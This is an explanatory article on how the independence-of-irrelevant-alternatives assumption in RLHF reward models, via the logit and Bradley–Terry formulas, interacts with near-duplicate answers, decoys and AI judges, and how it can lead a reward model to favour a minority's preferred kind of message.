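# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in RLHF reward models and the incentives it creates

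## What does it mean for a reward model to assume independence of irrelevant alternatives?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between texts. Developers collect the choices, use them to fit a reward model that gives each text a numerical score, and then train the language model to write texts with high scores. Turning choices into scores requires a theory of how people choose. The usual theory assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of someone picking one text over another don't depend on which other texts are available.

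*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the assumption with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: dog, cat and feline. Half of the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and those who prefer cats don't care whether the guess is "cat" or "feline". If they are offered only dog and cat, half pick dog. If they are offered all three words, half should still pick dog, and a quarter each should pick cat and feline. The standard choice model, with equal scores for the three words, predicts that 1/2 pick dog in the first case but only 1/3 in the second. Adding a synonym for cat lowers the predicted share for dog even though no one's preferences have changed.

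### From choices to scores to a policy

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a vast body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on sample answers from experts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) places RLHF after these two stages. The model that enters RLHF is the base policy. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over messages, and a message is one complete text, such as an answer to a prompt.

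RLHF starts with a dataset of choices. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads a prompt and a choice set of messages and picks the best one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One message is a polite draft apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The judge picks the first, and that choice becomes one entry in the dataset. Most developers show the judge two messages at a time, but some show a longer list or ask for a ranking.

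Next comes the reward model, which takes a message together with its prompt and returns one number, the score. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues it is itself a small language model with a final layer that outputs this number. A formula then has to connect scores with choices, and the usual one is the logit model. Write r(x) for the score of message x and S for the choice set. The chance that a judge picks x from S is

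P(x | S) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over every message y in S. With two messages this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which only the difference between the scores counts:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If two messages have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring message has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

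Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices would have been as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the cross-entropy loss,

L(r) = − Σ ln P(x | S),

where the sum runs over all recorded choices, x is the message the judge chose and S is the set it came from. If 70 of 100 judges prefer x to y, the loss is lowest when r(x) exceeds r(y) by ln(70/30), about 0.85, because the model then predicts exactly 70%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit, a model that economists had long used for choices such as how to travel through a city.

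The last stage trains the policy. Write π(x) for the probability that the policy produces message x, and π₀(x) for the same probability under the base policy. Developers look for the policy that maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / π₀(x)).

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is zero when the policy matches the base policy and grows as the policy shifts probability to messages that the base policy rarely produces. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring message.

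The problem has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The formula multiplies each message's base probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty strength, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving the formula for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

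The penalty strength, β, determines how much a difference in scores affects the policy. Take two messages that the base policy writes equally often and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to one. So if the penalty is weak and the reward model mistakenly scores the worse message modestly higher, the optimal policy will almost never write the better one.

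Z is a sum over every possible message, so nobody can compute it for real text. Developers instead approach the optimum step by step with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* so that β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) replaces the score, and fits the policy directly to the judges' choices. Its loss still uses the logit model, so DPO also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

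### Luce's ratio condition

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated the condition for choice probabilities in 1959. Take any two messages x and y, and any two choice sets S and T that both contain them. IIA requires that

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

The logit model satisfies this because the two probabilities in each ratio share a denominator, which cancels:

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = exp(r(x)) / exp(r(y)) = exp(r(x) − r(y)).

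The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so the ratio is the same for T. Adding a new message can lower the probabilities of both x and y, but only by the same proportion. For example, adding "feline" must reduce the probability of "dog" by the same proportion as that of "cat".

IIA also implies the logit model, so the two are equivalent assumptions about choice probabilities, as long as none of those probabilities is zero. To show this, we can give one message a score of 0 and every other message the logarithm of its odds against that one. If IIA holds, the logit model with these scores reproduces the choice probabilities in every choice set.

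Assuming IIA makes people's choices simpler to model. Ten messages form 1,013 different choice sets of two or more, and people's choices from each could in principle follow a different pattern. Under IIA, nine numbers determine the choice probabilities for every set. A developer can then use choices between pairs to predict choices from longer lists, or to compare two messages that no judge saw side by side.

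Pairwise data cannot show what happens when a third message joins the set, but the logit model also restricts the odds between pairs. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests this restriction on public votes between chatbots and calls it the product rule, meaning that odds multiply along a chain. If x beats y by two to one and y beats z by three to one, x must beat z by six to one.

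### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection in 1960, a year after Luce's book. Bakshi and colleagues recall that his example involved two recordings of one piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. In their version, a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. *Debreu's choice model*, an article in *Theory and Decision*, gives the expected result: the probability of driving stays the same and the probability of taking the blue bus halves. The odds of driving against taking the blue bus therefore change from 1:1 to 2:1. The logit model must keep them at 1:1, so it predicts that only a third of travellers will drive.

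*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a starker version of this pattern, with three buses of different colours and one train. A traveller offered the train and any one bus chooses the bus 60% of the time. Offered all four, the traveller chooses each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. The train therefore loses to every bus in pairwise choices but is chosen twice as often as any bus from the full set. Someone who tends to prefer buses and ignores their colour will choose this way, but Luce's rule cannot reproduce these choices if each vehicle has one fixed value. Economists who estimate choice models call this the duplicates problem.

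Gul and colleagues also point out that two options are not duplicates just because they are physically alike. If the traveller cares about colour, the red bus and the blue bus are different goods. Similarly, a formal and a chatty wording of the same fact are near-duplicates, meaning messages of almost exactly equal value, for a judge who wants only the fact, but not for one who cares about tone.

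The problem is much larger for text than for transport, because almost any answer can be reworded in a great many ways. Xu and colleagues conclude from the existence of these equivalent messages that human preferences for text violate IIA, but how far real judges depart from the ratio condition has to be measured.

No single set of reward model scores fits both pet choice sets. Equal scores reproduce the even split between dog and cat. To reproduce shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the score of dog must exceed that of cat by ln 2, about 0.69, but the model then predicts that dog will beat cat by two to one when only those two are offered. The model overrates dog only because cat appeared alongside a synonym. Xu and colleagues show that, in other proportions, the same mechanism can put the less popular kind of message ahead.

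### Independent and shared tastes

The logit model can also be derived from assumptions about individual tastes, and the derivation shows where IIA comes from. Suppose a judge values message x at r(x) + e(x), where r(x) is common to all judges and e(x) is the judge's own taste, which looks random to anyone who does not know the judge. In an example from Xu and colleagues, r(x) is a dinner recipe's general appeal and e(x) is what a particular diner happens to fancy. Each judge picks the message with the highest total. If the tastes for different messages are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, then the logit formula gives exactly the share of judges who pick x.

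The error in the pet example comes from assuming independence. The model draws a person's taste for "cat" and "feline" separately, as if liking one word told us nothing about liking the other. The cat side therefore gets two draws and the dog side gets one, so with equal scores the better cat draw beats the dog draw two times in three. A real cat lover has the same taste for both words. If the synonyms shared a single draw, the cat side would win half the time, however many synonyms were on the list.

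According to the manual of the statistics package Stata, the plausibility of IIA depends on whether these random terms are independent across the alternatives or might be correlated. Independence alone does not guarantee IIA exactly, however. Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that if people's tastes for different objects are independent draws from one common distribution, and choice sets of three are included, only the Gumbel distribution yields Luce's condition exactly. Independent tastes with a normal distribution, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, give almost the same predictions for pairs but are not equivalent. In the pet example, three independent normal tastes with equal scores also give dog 1/3, by symmetry.

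Duplicates cause no problem when every option is duplicated equally. In Yellott's example, a guest chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and on another occasion chooses from a table with several identical servings of each drink, in equal numbers. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should be the same both times, and IIA implies that it is. Problems arise when the duplication is uneven, such as one word for dogs and two for cats, and nothing in the way a language model generates messages keeps the numbers even.

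IIA can also fail when every judge satisfies it, because RLHF datasets usually pool the choices of many people. Suppose that half the judges score dog at 3 and each cat word at 0, that the other half score dog at 0 and each cat word at 3, and that every judge chooses by the logit formula, which satisfies IIA. When the only options are dog and cat, dog gets 50% of the choices. When feline is added, dog gets 47% and cat gets 27%, so the odds of dog against cat rise from 1 to about 1.75. Xu and colleagues do most of their analysis with an extreme version of this population, which they call a dichotomy model. It has two kinds of people and two kinds of message, and each person wants only one kind of message and is indifferent between messages of that kind.

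### Arrow's condition and separate scoring

Voting theorists use the name IIA for a different condition, which Kenneth Arrow made famous. It applies to rules for combining many people's rankings into one, and requires the group's ordering of x and y to depend only on how the individuals order x and y. Luce's condition is instead about the probabilities with which people choose.

The Borda count, which gives a message one point for every message that a judge ranks below it, fails Arrow's condition. For example, if three judges rank three messages in the order x, y, z and two judges rank them y, z, x, then y gets 7 points, x gets 6 and z gets 2. Without z, x beats y by 3 points to 2. The group's order of x and y flips even though no judge has changed how they rank the two.

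When judges compare every pair of messages equally often, the best-fitting scores in a Bradley–Terry reward model rank messages by their average win rates, as the Borda count does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). Message x wins 60% of its comparisons with y and 60% of those with z, for an average of 60%. Message y wins 40% of its comparisons with x and all of those with z, for an average of 70%. The model therefore gives y a higher score than x, even though three in five judges prefer x to y.

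This reward model satisfies Luce's condition, since its predicted odds of x against y are the same in every choice set. Arrow's condition fails earlier, in the procedure that turned five rankings into three scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise notes that reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

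Separate scoring is a third thing, and it is a format. The reward model looks at one message at a time and returns a number without regard to the other messages that the judge saw or that the policy might write. The format does not determine how the numbers translate into choices. Bakshi and colleagues work through a model in which every item has a single score but the random tastes follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. With σ for the spread of the tastes, ρ for the correlation between the tastes for x and y, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

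P(x beats y) = Φ( (r(x) − r(y)) / (σ √(2(1 − ρ))) ).

As ρ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks, so even a small gap in scores makes one item almost certain to be preferred. Two near-copies share most of what a judge might like or dislike about them, so the comparison depends on the few details in which they differ. If the correlations among three items are unequal, a model with one score per item and the same spread for every pair can match the preference probabilities for all three pairs only by coincidence.

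In the pet example, this model violates IIA even though the three scores are equal. Suppose the tastes for cat and feline have a correlation of 0.8, and the taste for dog is independent of both. Each pair still splits evenly, as in the logit model, but in the choice among all three, dog wins 43% of the time instead of a third. As the correlation approaches 1, dog's share approaches a half. A developer could therefore give up IIA and still use a reward model that scores each message separately, by replacing the logit formula with a choice model that allows correlated tastes.

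Chance error in a learned score is a separate problem. A reward model fitted to a few hundred choices may overrate a message by accident under any choice formula, and more choices from the same judges will shrink that error. But more choices from the set of dog, cat and feline will not correct the logit model's mistake about dogs, because they only bring the fitted gap closer to ln 2.

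## Do the people and models that judge text violate the assumption?

Xu and colleagues argue that text violates IIA because paraphrases exist. Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a detailed one, and a developer adds a paraphrase of the detailed answer. The 60 have no reason to switch. The other 40 now divide between two detailed answers, say 20 each, so the odds of the short answer against the original detailed one rise from 1.5:1 to 3:1. Choice researchers call this the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mainly from the options most like it. Under IIA, the odds would stay at 1.5:1 and, if the paraphrase were as popular as the original, the short answer's share would fall from 60% to 43%.

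The argument does not require judges to be indifferent between the two detailed answers. If all 40 preferred the paraphrase, nobody would choose the original, and its odds against the short answer would change even more. But the argument does depend on why judges disagree, which in the example is that they want different things. If they all wanted the same thing and disagreed only because they misjudged each message at random, a judge might overrate the paraphrase after underrating the original, so the paraphrase would take choices from the short answer too. If those errors were independent and Gumbel-distributed, IIA would hold even for an exact copy. Real disagreement probably has both sources, so the existence of paraphrases makes a violation likely but does not determine its size.

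### Attraction and compromise effects

An added option can also change people's choices without duplicating an existing one. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that needs a nurse and values clinical decision-making and patient care equally. Candidate A has 3 years of experience in decision-making and 6 in patient care, and candidate B has 6 and 3. A third candidate, with 2 and 5, has less experience than A in both areas but more than B in patient care. The attraction effect, or decoy effect, occurs if the third candidate's presence makes the hospital more likely to choose A.

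The compromise effect requires a third candidate who is not clearly worse than either of the other two. If that candidate has 1 year in decision-making and 8 in patient care, A becomes the middle option, which people tend to favour.

Both effects can violate a weaker condition than IIA called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The similarity effect doesn't violate regularity, since no answer's share went up in the paraphrase example. This difference limits how the logit model can be repaired. If each person attaches a fixed value to every option and picks the best, a new option can replace their old favourite but can't make them switch to another old option. A model with correlated tastes works this way, so it can account for paraphrases but not for a decoy that raises its target's share.

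A slightly worse paraphrase could trigger the similarity and attraction effects at once. Some judges would choose it over the original, while others would find the original more appealing by comparison. An experiment with decoys therefore can't show how a judge treats near-duplicates.

### Evidence from human choices

Researchers have found violations of IIA in many kinds of human choice, according to *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025). In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) ran statistical tests on a variety of datasets to see how often the assumption fails. If IIA holds, certain quantities should have the same distribution whichever choice set they come from, and the tests are based on this property. One such quantity is the share of people who pick x among those who pick either x or y.

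In *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Fry and Harris applied several standard tests and found that whether they rejected IIA depended on both the test and the variant of it they used. Experiments that vary the choice set give clearer evidence than observational data. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* takes this approach to judgments of which item most resembles a target. It uses one dataset of choice sets designed to provoke violations and another of random sets drawn from the same items.

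The attraction effect has a longer experimental record. Valkanova and Yordanov trace it from a 1982 consumer study to experiments on policy choices, gambles, hiring and mate choice in frogs. Two teams reported in 2014 that they had failed to reproduce it in people. The 1982 team replied that it reappears reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. So people do violate IIA, but the size of the attraction effect depends heavily on how experimenters present the options.

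No study appears to have tested IIA directly on people choosing between answers from a language model. Such a test would show some judges two answers to a prompt and others the same two plus a paraphrase of one. If judges split evenly between the two answers at first, and the paraphrase then took half the share of the answer it copied, the odds of choosing the other answer over the copied one would double. Detecting a change of that size with 80% power would take about 160 choices from each set, which is affordable. Ordinary preference data can't replace this experiment because it is mostly pairwise.

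### AI judges comparing answers

When an AI judge supplies the preference data, its violations of IIA can distort the reward model, regardless of what people would have chosen. These violations are not evidence that people would violate IIA in the same way.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to RLHF. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several answers to each, and two judges from Meta's LLaMA 3 family, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the judge ranked answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. The researchers counted how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

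When the third answer was listed last, the smaller judge reversed its ranking of A and B in 10.5% of samples and the larger judge in 7.1%. When the third answer was listed first, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. A and B stayed in the same relative order throughout, so swapping their positions can't explain the reversals.

These rates don't measure the ratio condition. The odds between A and B can change a lot without reversing their order, and a tiny change can reverse it when the two are nearly tied. Random variation could also produce reversals. A judge that ranks A above B 95% of the time, whatever the third answer, will give opposite orders in 9.5% of pairs of trials. Tripathi and colleagues give neither a sample size for this test nor a reversal rate for repeated rankings of the same set. They also didn't control how closely C and D resembled A or B, so the result doesn't distinguish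 a similarity effect from an attraction effect.

In another of their experiments, GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every formatting instruction in a prompt, then made versions that differed only in style, such as a more assertive one. Four AI judges compared the versions. They were told to consider only the formatting and could declare a tie, but they did so in just 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave equally compliant answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. So an AI judge comparing two messages may not treat them as near-duplicates, even when they are equivalent under its instructions.

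### A clone test on a decision model

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested near-duplicates directly on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The tasks were to identify what a bank customer or digital assistant user wants and to sort news stories by topic.

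For each of 2,500 texts, the researchers first offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one. They then added a third option, which in the clone test was a paraphrase of the wrong label. The main analysis of this test covers 547 customer and assistant requests for which both original labels received at least 5% of the probability. Under Luce's rule, an equally strong paraphrase takes probability from both labels. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory in which people discard options that lack some desired feature. His theory predicts that the paraphrase will take probability only from the label it copies.

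| Option | Before | After (measured) | After (Luce) | After (Tversky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.49 | 0.656 |
| Wrong label | 0.344 | 0.236 | 0.255 | 0.172 |
| Paraphrase of wrong label | – | 0.124 | 0.255 | 0.172 |

The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, as Tversky's theory predicts, but the two wrong wordings split the rest unequally. The odds of the correct label against the original wrong one rose by a factor of 1.44 on average. Luce's rule predicts no change, and Tversky's theory predicts a doubling. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev treats a paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original.

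Other added options changed the odds too. A label that resembled the wrong one raised the odds of the correct label by about 10%, which fits a similarity effect and contradicts an attraction effect. A label from an unrelated subject received at most 0.1% of the probability, but adding it typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.22 to 1.26 in one direction or the other. Random variation between runs changed them by a factor of 1.16 to 1.19. The logit formula can't produce this change if each option has a fixed score. Rajput and colleagues suggest that Jev processes the list as a whole, so each option's score depends on the others.

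Kev-4B, a smaller model than Jev, scores each option separately and then converts the scores into shares. Adding a third option barely changed its odds between the original labels. But when the third option was a paraphrase of the wrong label, the odds of the correct label against the two wrong wordings combined fell by 43%, compared with 10% for Jev and 50% under Luce's rule. Because Kev-4B nearly satisfied IIA, it gave the wrong answer extra weight when that answer appeared in two wordings.

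The clone test is good evidence about one version of one model, although a language model drafted the paraphrases and no person reviewed them. Its main limitation for RLHF is that the labeling task had a right answer. Jev's probabilities reflect uncertainty about that answer, whereas shares in preference data also reflect differences in what people want. Rajput and colleagues leave preference tasks to future work.

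*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeats part of the experiment on an open model, in a fine-tuned and a base version. Each doubling of the number of options multiplied the odds of the correct label against its rival by 2.2 to 7.9 in the fine-tuned version and by 1.3 to 1.7 in the base version. In Jev, by contrast, long lists of unrelated options shifted the odds against the correct label. Both Jev and the open model violate IIA, but the direction of the change in one doesn't predict the direction in the other. *Rigel-Ladon* did not control the similarity of the added options, so it is not a second clone test.

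### Decoys and inferior options

In 2024, Valkanova and Yordanov tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the attraction effect, using candidates for six jobs, including the nursing post. Each model chose between two candidates, then chose again with a decoy added. The researchers averaged over all six orders of the three candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and estimated GPT-4's from 600 sampled choices per condition.

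The decoy made its target more likely to get the job in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov present the average effects only in charts. For one order of the nursing candidates, the target's probability of being chosen rose from near zero to almost one. That case is extreme, since the order of the candidates strongly affected the choices even without a decoy. A detailed warning about decoys did not significantly reduce the average bias. Both models are now old, and the experiment used short lists of qualifications, where a judge can easily see that one candidate is worse than another, which is rarely so easy with two long answers.

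In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve newer language models with a different kind of inferior option. They asked the models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. The third portfolio isn't a near-duplicate of either of the first two, and because it is worse than both, it doesn't favour one over the other as a classic decoy would. Valkanova and Yordanov found that options of this kind had little effect on hiring choices.

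Buchanan and Foster measure the change with an index,

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)),

where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. If every choice set had the same shift, these values would mean changes in the odds by factors of about 15 and 1.17. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.301.

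The figures for Gemma and Llama are more reliable because the researchers could read those models' exact probabilities from 930 prompts per model. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they had to estimate probabilities from 50 responses per choice set, and sampling error alone would push the index below 1.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the violations come from position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its label or place in the list. They also offered each model two identical portfolios, and Gemma 4 put nearly all its probability on one label. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was just as biased and scored 0.802 on the IIA index. Across the twelve models, the correlation between position bias and the IIA index is only about 0.24, so position bias can't fully explain the violations.

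The same models ranked portfolios consistently. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x). The added option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. A reward model's scores would reflect such a change. If a third option triples the odds that an AI judge picks one message over another, the score gap that fits those choices grows by ln 3, about 1.1, although neither message has changed.

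## How can the less popular kind of message get the higher score?

In the pet example, a synonym for "cat" raised the fitted score of "dog" although equal numbers of people liked the two animals. The same mechanism can give a minority's favourite the higher score when most people want one kind of message and the choice set contains several messages of that kind. The majority divides its choices among those messages, while the minority always chooses the one message it likes. The logit model can fit these shares only by giving each of the majority's messages a lower score. Xu and colleagues prove that RLHF can fail in this way and demonstrate the reversal in a small reward model.

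### The dichotomy model

The proofs assume the dichotomy model, in which each person wants only one of two kinds of message. A person picks at random among the messages of that kind in the choice set, or among all the messages if there are none.

Suppose the messages are answers to one prompt, where kind 1 answers are short and kind 2 answers are detailed. Suppose also that 60% of people want a short answer and the rest want a detailed one. If everyone cares equally about getting the kind they want, a policy that can write only one answer should write a short one, because that satisfies 60% of people instead of 40%. A reward model should therefore give short answers the higher score.

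The dichotomy model leaves out differences in quality between two short answers, any middle ground between short and detailed, and how strongly people feel. If the 40% needed detail badly and the 60% only mildly preferred brevity, the detailed answer might be the better one to write, but this kind of choice data could not show that. The model makes the population's choices easy to predict in every choice set, so any mistake in the fitted scores comes from the choice formula.

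### Two short answers and one detailed answer

If people choose among two short answers and one detailed answer, and the 60% who want brevity split evenly between the short ones, each short answer gets 30% of the choices and the detailed answer gets 40%.

Both short answers receive the same score, r₁, because people choose them equally often. Write r₂ for the score of the detailed answer. The best-fitting scores reproduce the observed odds of the detailed answer against one short answer, which are 0.4 to 0.3, so

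r₂ − r₁ = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

The detailed answer gets the higher score. If the same people choose between one short answer and one detailed answer, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the fitted scores have the right order:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41.

The reward model trained on the triple fits it perfectly, but its scores give the wrong prediction for a comparison between one short answer and one detailed answer. They imply that the detailed answer would win 57% of the time, when it would actually win 40%.

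The calculation works for any mixture. With a short answers and b detailed answers in the set, and a share p of people who want short ones, each short answer gets p/a of the choices and each detailed answer gets (1 − p)/b. The fitted gap is

r₁ − r₂ = ln( (p/a) / ((1 − p)/b) ).

The score therefore measures support per message. With p at 60%, different choice sets give the following results.

| Short answers | Detailed answers | Kind with the higher score | Gap |
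|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | short | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | short | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2 | short | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | detailed | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | detailed | 0.69 |

Detailed answers score higher whenever the share of people who want short answers is smaller than the share of short answers in the set. With two short answers and one detailed one, short answers score lower even if 66% of people want them. With three short answers and one detailed one, they score lower even if 74% do. A set with one short answer and two detailed ones gives the right order but exaggerates the gap, because the two detailed answers split the minority between them.

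Fitting scores to a dataset with different kinds of choice set produces a compromise between them. If half the recorded choices come from the pair and half from the triple with two short answers, short answers lead by only about 0.07 in the best-fitting scores.

The formula is at fault, since a triple can contain information that pairs lack. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-three choices can identify the correlations between normally distributed tastes, while pairwise choices cannot. In the example, the triple shows that the two short answers compete for the same people. The logit model cannot represent that competition, so it lowers their scores instead.

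A third option can also reverse a trained policy's preference for a different reason. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation of a policy trained with RLHF. With only options B and R in the data, the policy almost always produced B, the majority's favourite, but after a third option, G, was added, it almost always produced R. That experiment concerns Arrow's condition, whereas the reversal in the triple of answers comes from Luce's.

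### How sharply do people have to disagree?

The dichotomy model assumes that people who want a short answer never pick a detailed one when a short one is available. Real judges are less consistent, so it matters whether the reversal still happens when they sometimes pick the kind they don't want.

Suppose each person follows the logit formula, giving weight E to every message of the kind they want and weight 1 to every other message. In a choice between one short and one detailed answer, someone with E = 4 picks the kind they want 80% of the time. As E grows, the population approaches the dichotomy model.

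In the triple with two short answers, a person who wants brevity picks the detailed answer with probability 1/(2E + 1), and a person who wants detail picks it with probability E/(E + 2). The detailed answer gets the higher fitted score if its total share exceeds one third:

0.6/(2E + 1) + 0.4E/(E + 2) > 1/3.

This simplifies to (E − 1)(E − 4) > 0. Since E is greater than 1, the reversal requires E to be greater than 4, which means each group must pick its own kind more than 80% of the time when choosing between the two.

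With E = 20, or about 95% consistency, detailed answers lead by 0.20, compared with 0.29 in the dichotomy model. With E = 3, or 75% consistency, short answers lead by only 0.03, whereas they would lead by 0.20 if the same people compared answers in pairs. So when tastes are weaker, the extra short answer removes most of the majority's lead without reversing it.

More duplicates make the reversal easier. With a 60% majority, three short answers and one detailed answer, the reversal happens only if each group picks its own kind more than 70% of the time. With a very large number of short answers, that threshold approaches 60%. If the majority were larger, it would take more duplicates or sharper disagreement for its preferred kind to get the lower score.

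### The threshold for messages from the base policy

Developers rarely decide in advance how many messages of each kind a judge will see. A language model writes the candidates, so the mixture depends on how often it produces each kind. Xu and colleagues express the condition for failure in terms of ζ, the share of the base policy's messages that are of kind 1. Let N be the number of messages in each choice set, all sampled independently from the base policy.

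Some sets will contain only one kind of message. People pick from these at random, and the logit model predicts random picks whatever the gap between r₁ and r₂, so only sets containing both kinds influence the gap.

When the two kinds have equal scores, the logit model predicts that a person will pick kind 1 from a mixed set with a probability equal to kind 1's share of the set. In reality, a share p of people pick kind 1 from every mixed set. If p is greater than the average share of kind 1 across mixed sets, raising r₁ from this starting point reduces the loss, and if p is smaller, lowering r₁ does. The loss has only one local minimum, so kind 1 ends up with the higher score in the first case and the lower score in the second.

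The threshold F is therefore the average share of kind 1 in mixed sets:

F = (ζ − ζᴺ) / (1 − ζᴺ − (1 − ζ)ᴺ).

The denominator is the probability that a set is mixed. In the numerator, ζ is the average share of kind 1 across all sets, and subtracting ζᴺ removes the sets that are all kind 1.

Proposition 4 in the paper covers learning a reward and then training the policy. It assumes the dichotomy model, choice sets written by the base policy, and a popular kind of message whose support p is more than 1/2 but less than F. Under these conditions, the trained policy almost always writes the less popular kind as the dataset grows. Proposition 5 shows that DPO, which fits the policy directly to the choices, fails under the same threshold. The paper also covers two other training methods, inclusive learning and SLiC.

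For pairs, the formula gives

F = (ζ − ζ²) / (1 − ζ² − (1 − ζ)²) = ζ(1 − ζ) / (2ζ(1 − ζ)) = 1/2.

Every mixed pair has one message of each kind, so the average share is 1/2 regardless of which kind the base policy tends to produce. This failure requires p to lie between 1/2 and the average share, so it can't occur.

For triples, the formula simplifies to

F = (ζ − ζ³) / (3ζ(1 − ζ)) = (1 + ζ)/3.

For sets of four, with ζ = 0.8, it gives

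F = (0.8 − 0.4096) / (1 − 0.4096 − 0.0016) = 0.3904/0.5888 ≈ 0.66.

Xu and colleagues use a base share of 0.8 and support of 0.6 in their simulation. For triples, this puts the simulation exactly on the boundary, since the threshold at that base share is (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. With unlimited data, triples would give the two kinds equal scores, because the sets with two short answers and the sets with two detailed answers balance out. In any finite dataset, chance decides which kind scores slightly higher, so a failure with triples at these settings would be due to chance error. With sets of four, the same settings are clearly inside the failing region, and the best-fitting scores favour the less popular kind by about 0.30.

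### Why a better base policy is more likely to fail

If RLHF starts from a better base policy, meaning one that more often writes the kind of message most people want, more of the messages in the choice sets compete for the same people. This raises the threshold, so the popular kind can get the lower score even when a larger majority wants it.

| Base policy's share of the popular kind | F, pairs | F, triples | F, sets of four |
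|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Suppose that 62% of people want short answers and that judges choose from three answers at a time. If the base policy writes short answers 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.60 and short answers get the higher score. If further fine-tuning raises their share to 90%, the threshold rises to 0.63 and detailed answers get the higher score, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the base policy has improved.

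As the base policy's share of the popular kind approaches 100%, the threshold approaches 2/3 for triples and 3/4 for sets of four, because nearly every mixed set then has exactly one message of the less popular kind. Mixed sets also become rarer. At a base share of 95%, only about 14% of triples contain both kinds, so a developer needs more data to estimate the score gap. The less popular kind still ends up with the higher score if the majority is below the threshold.

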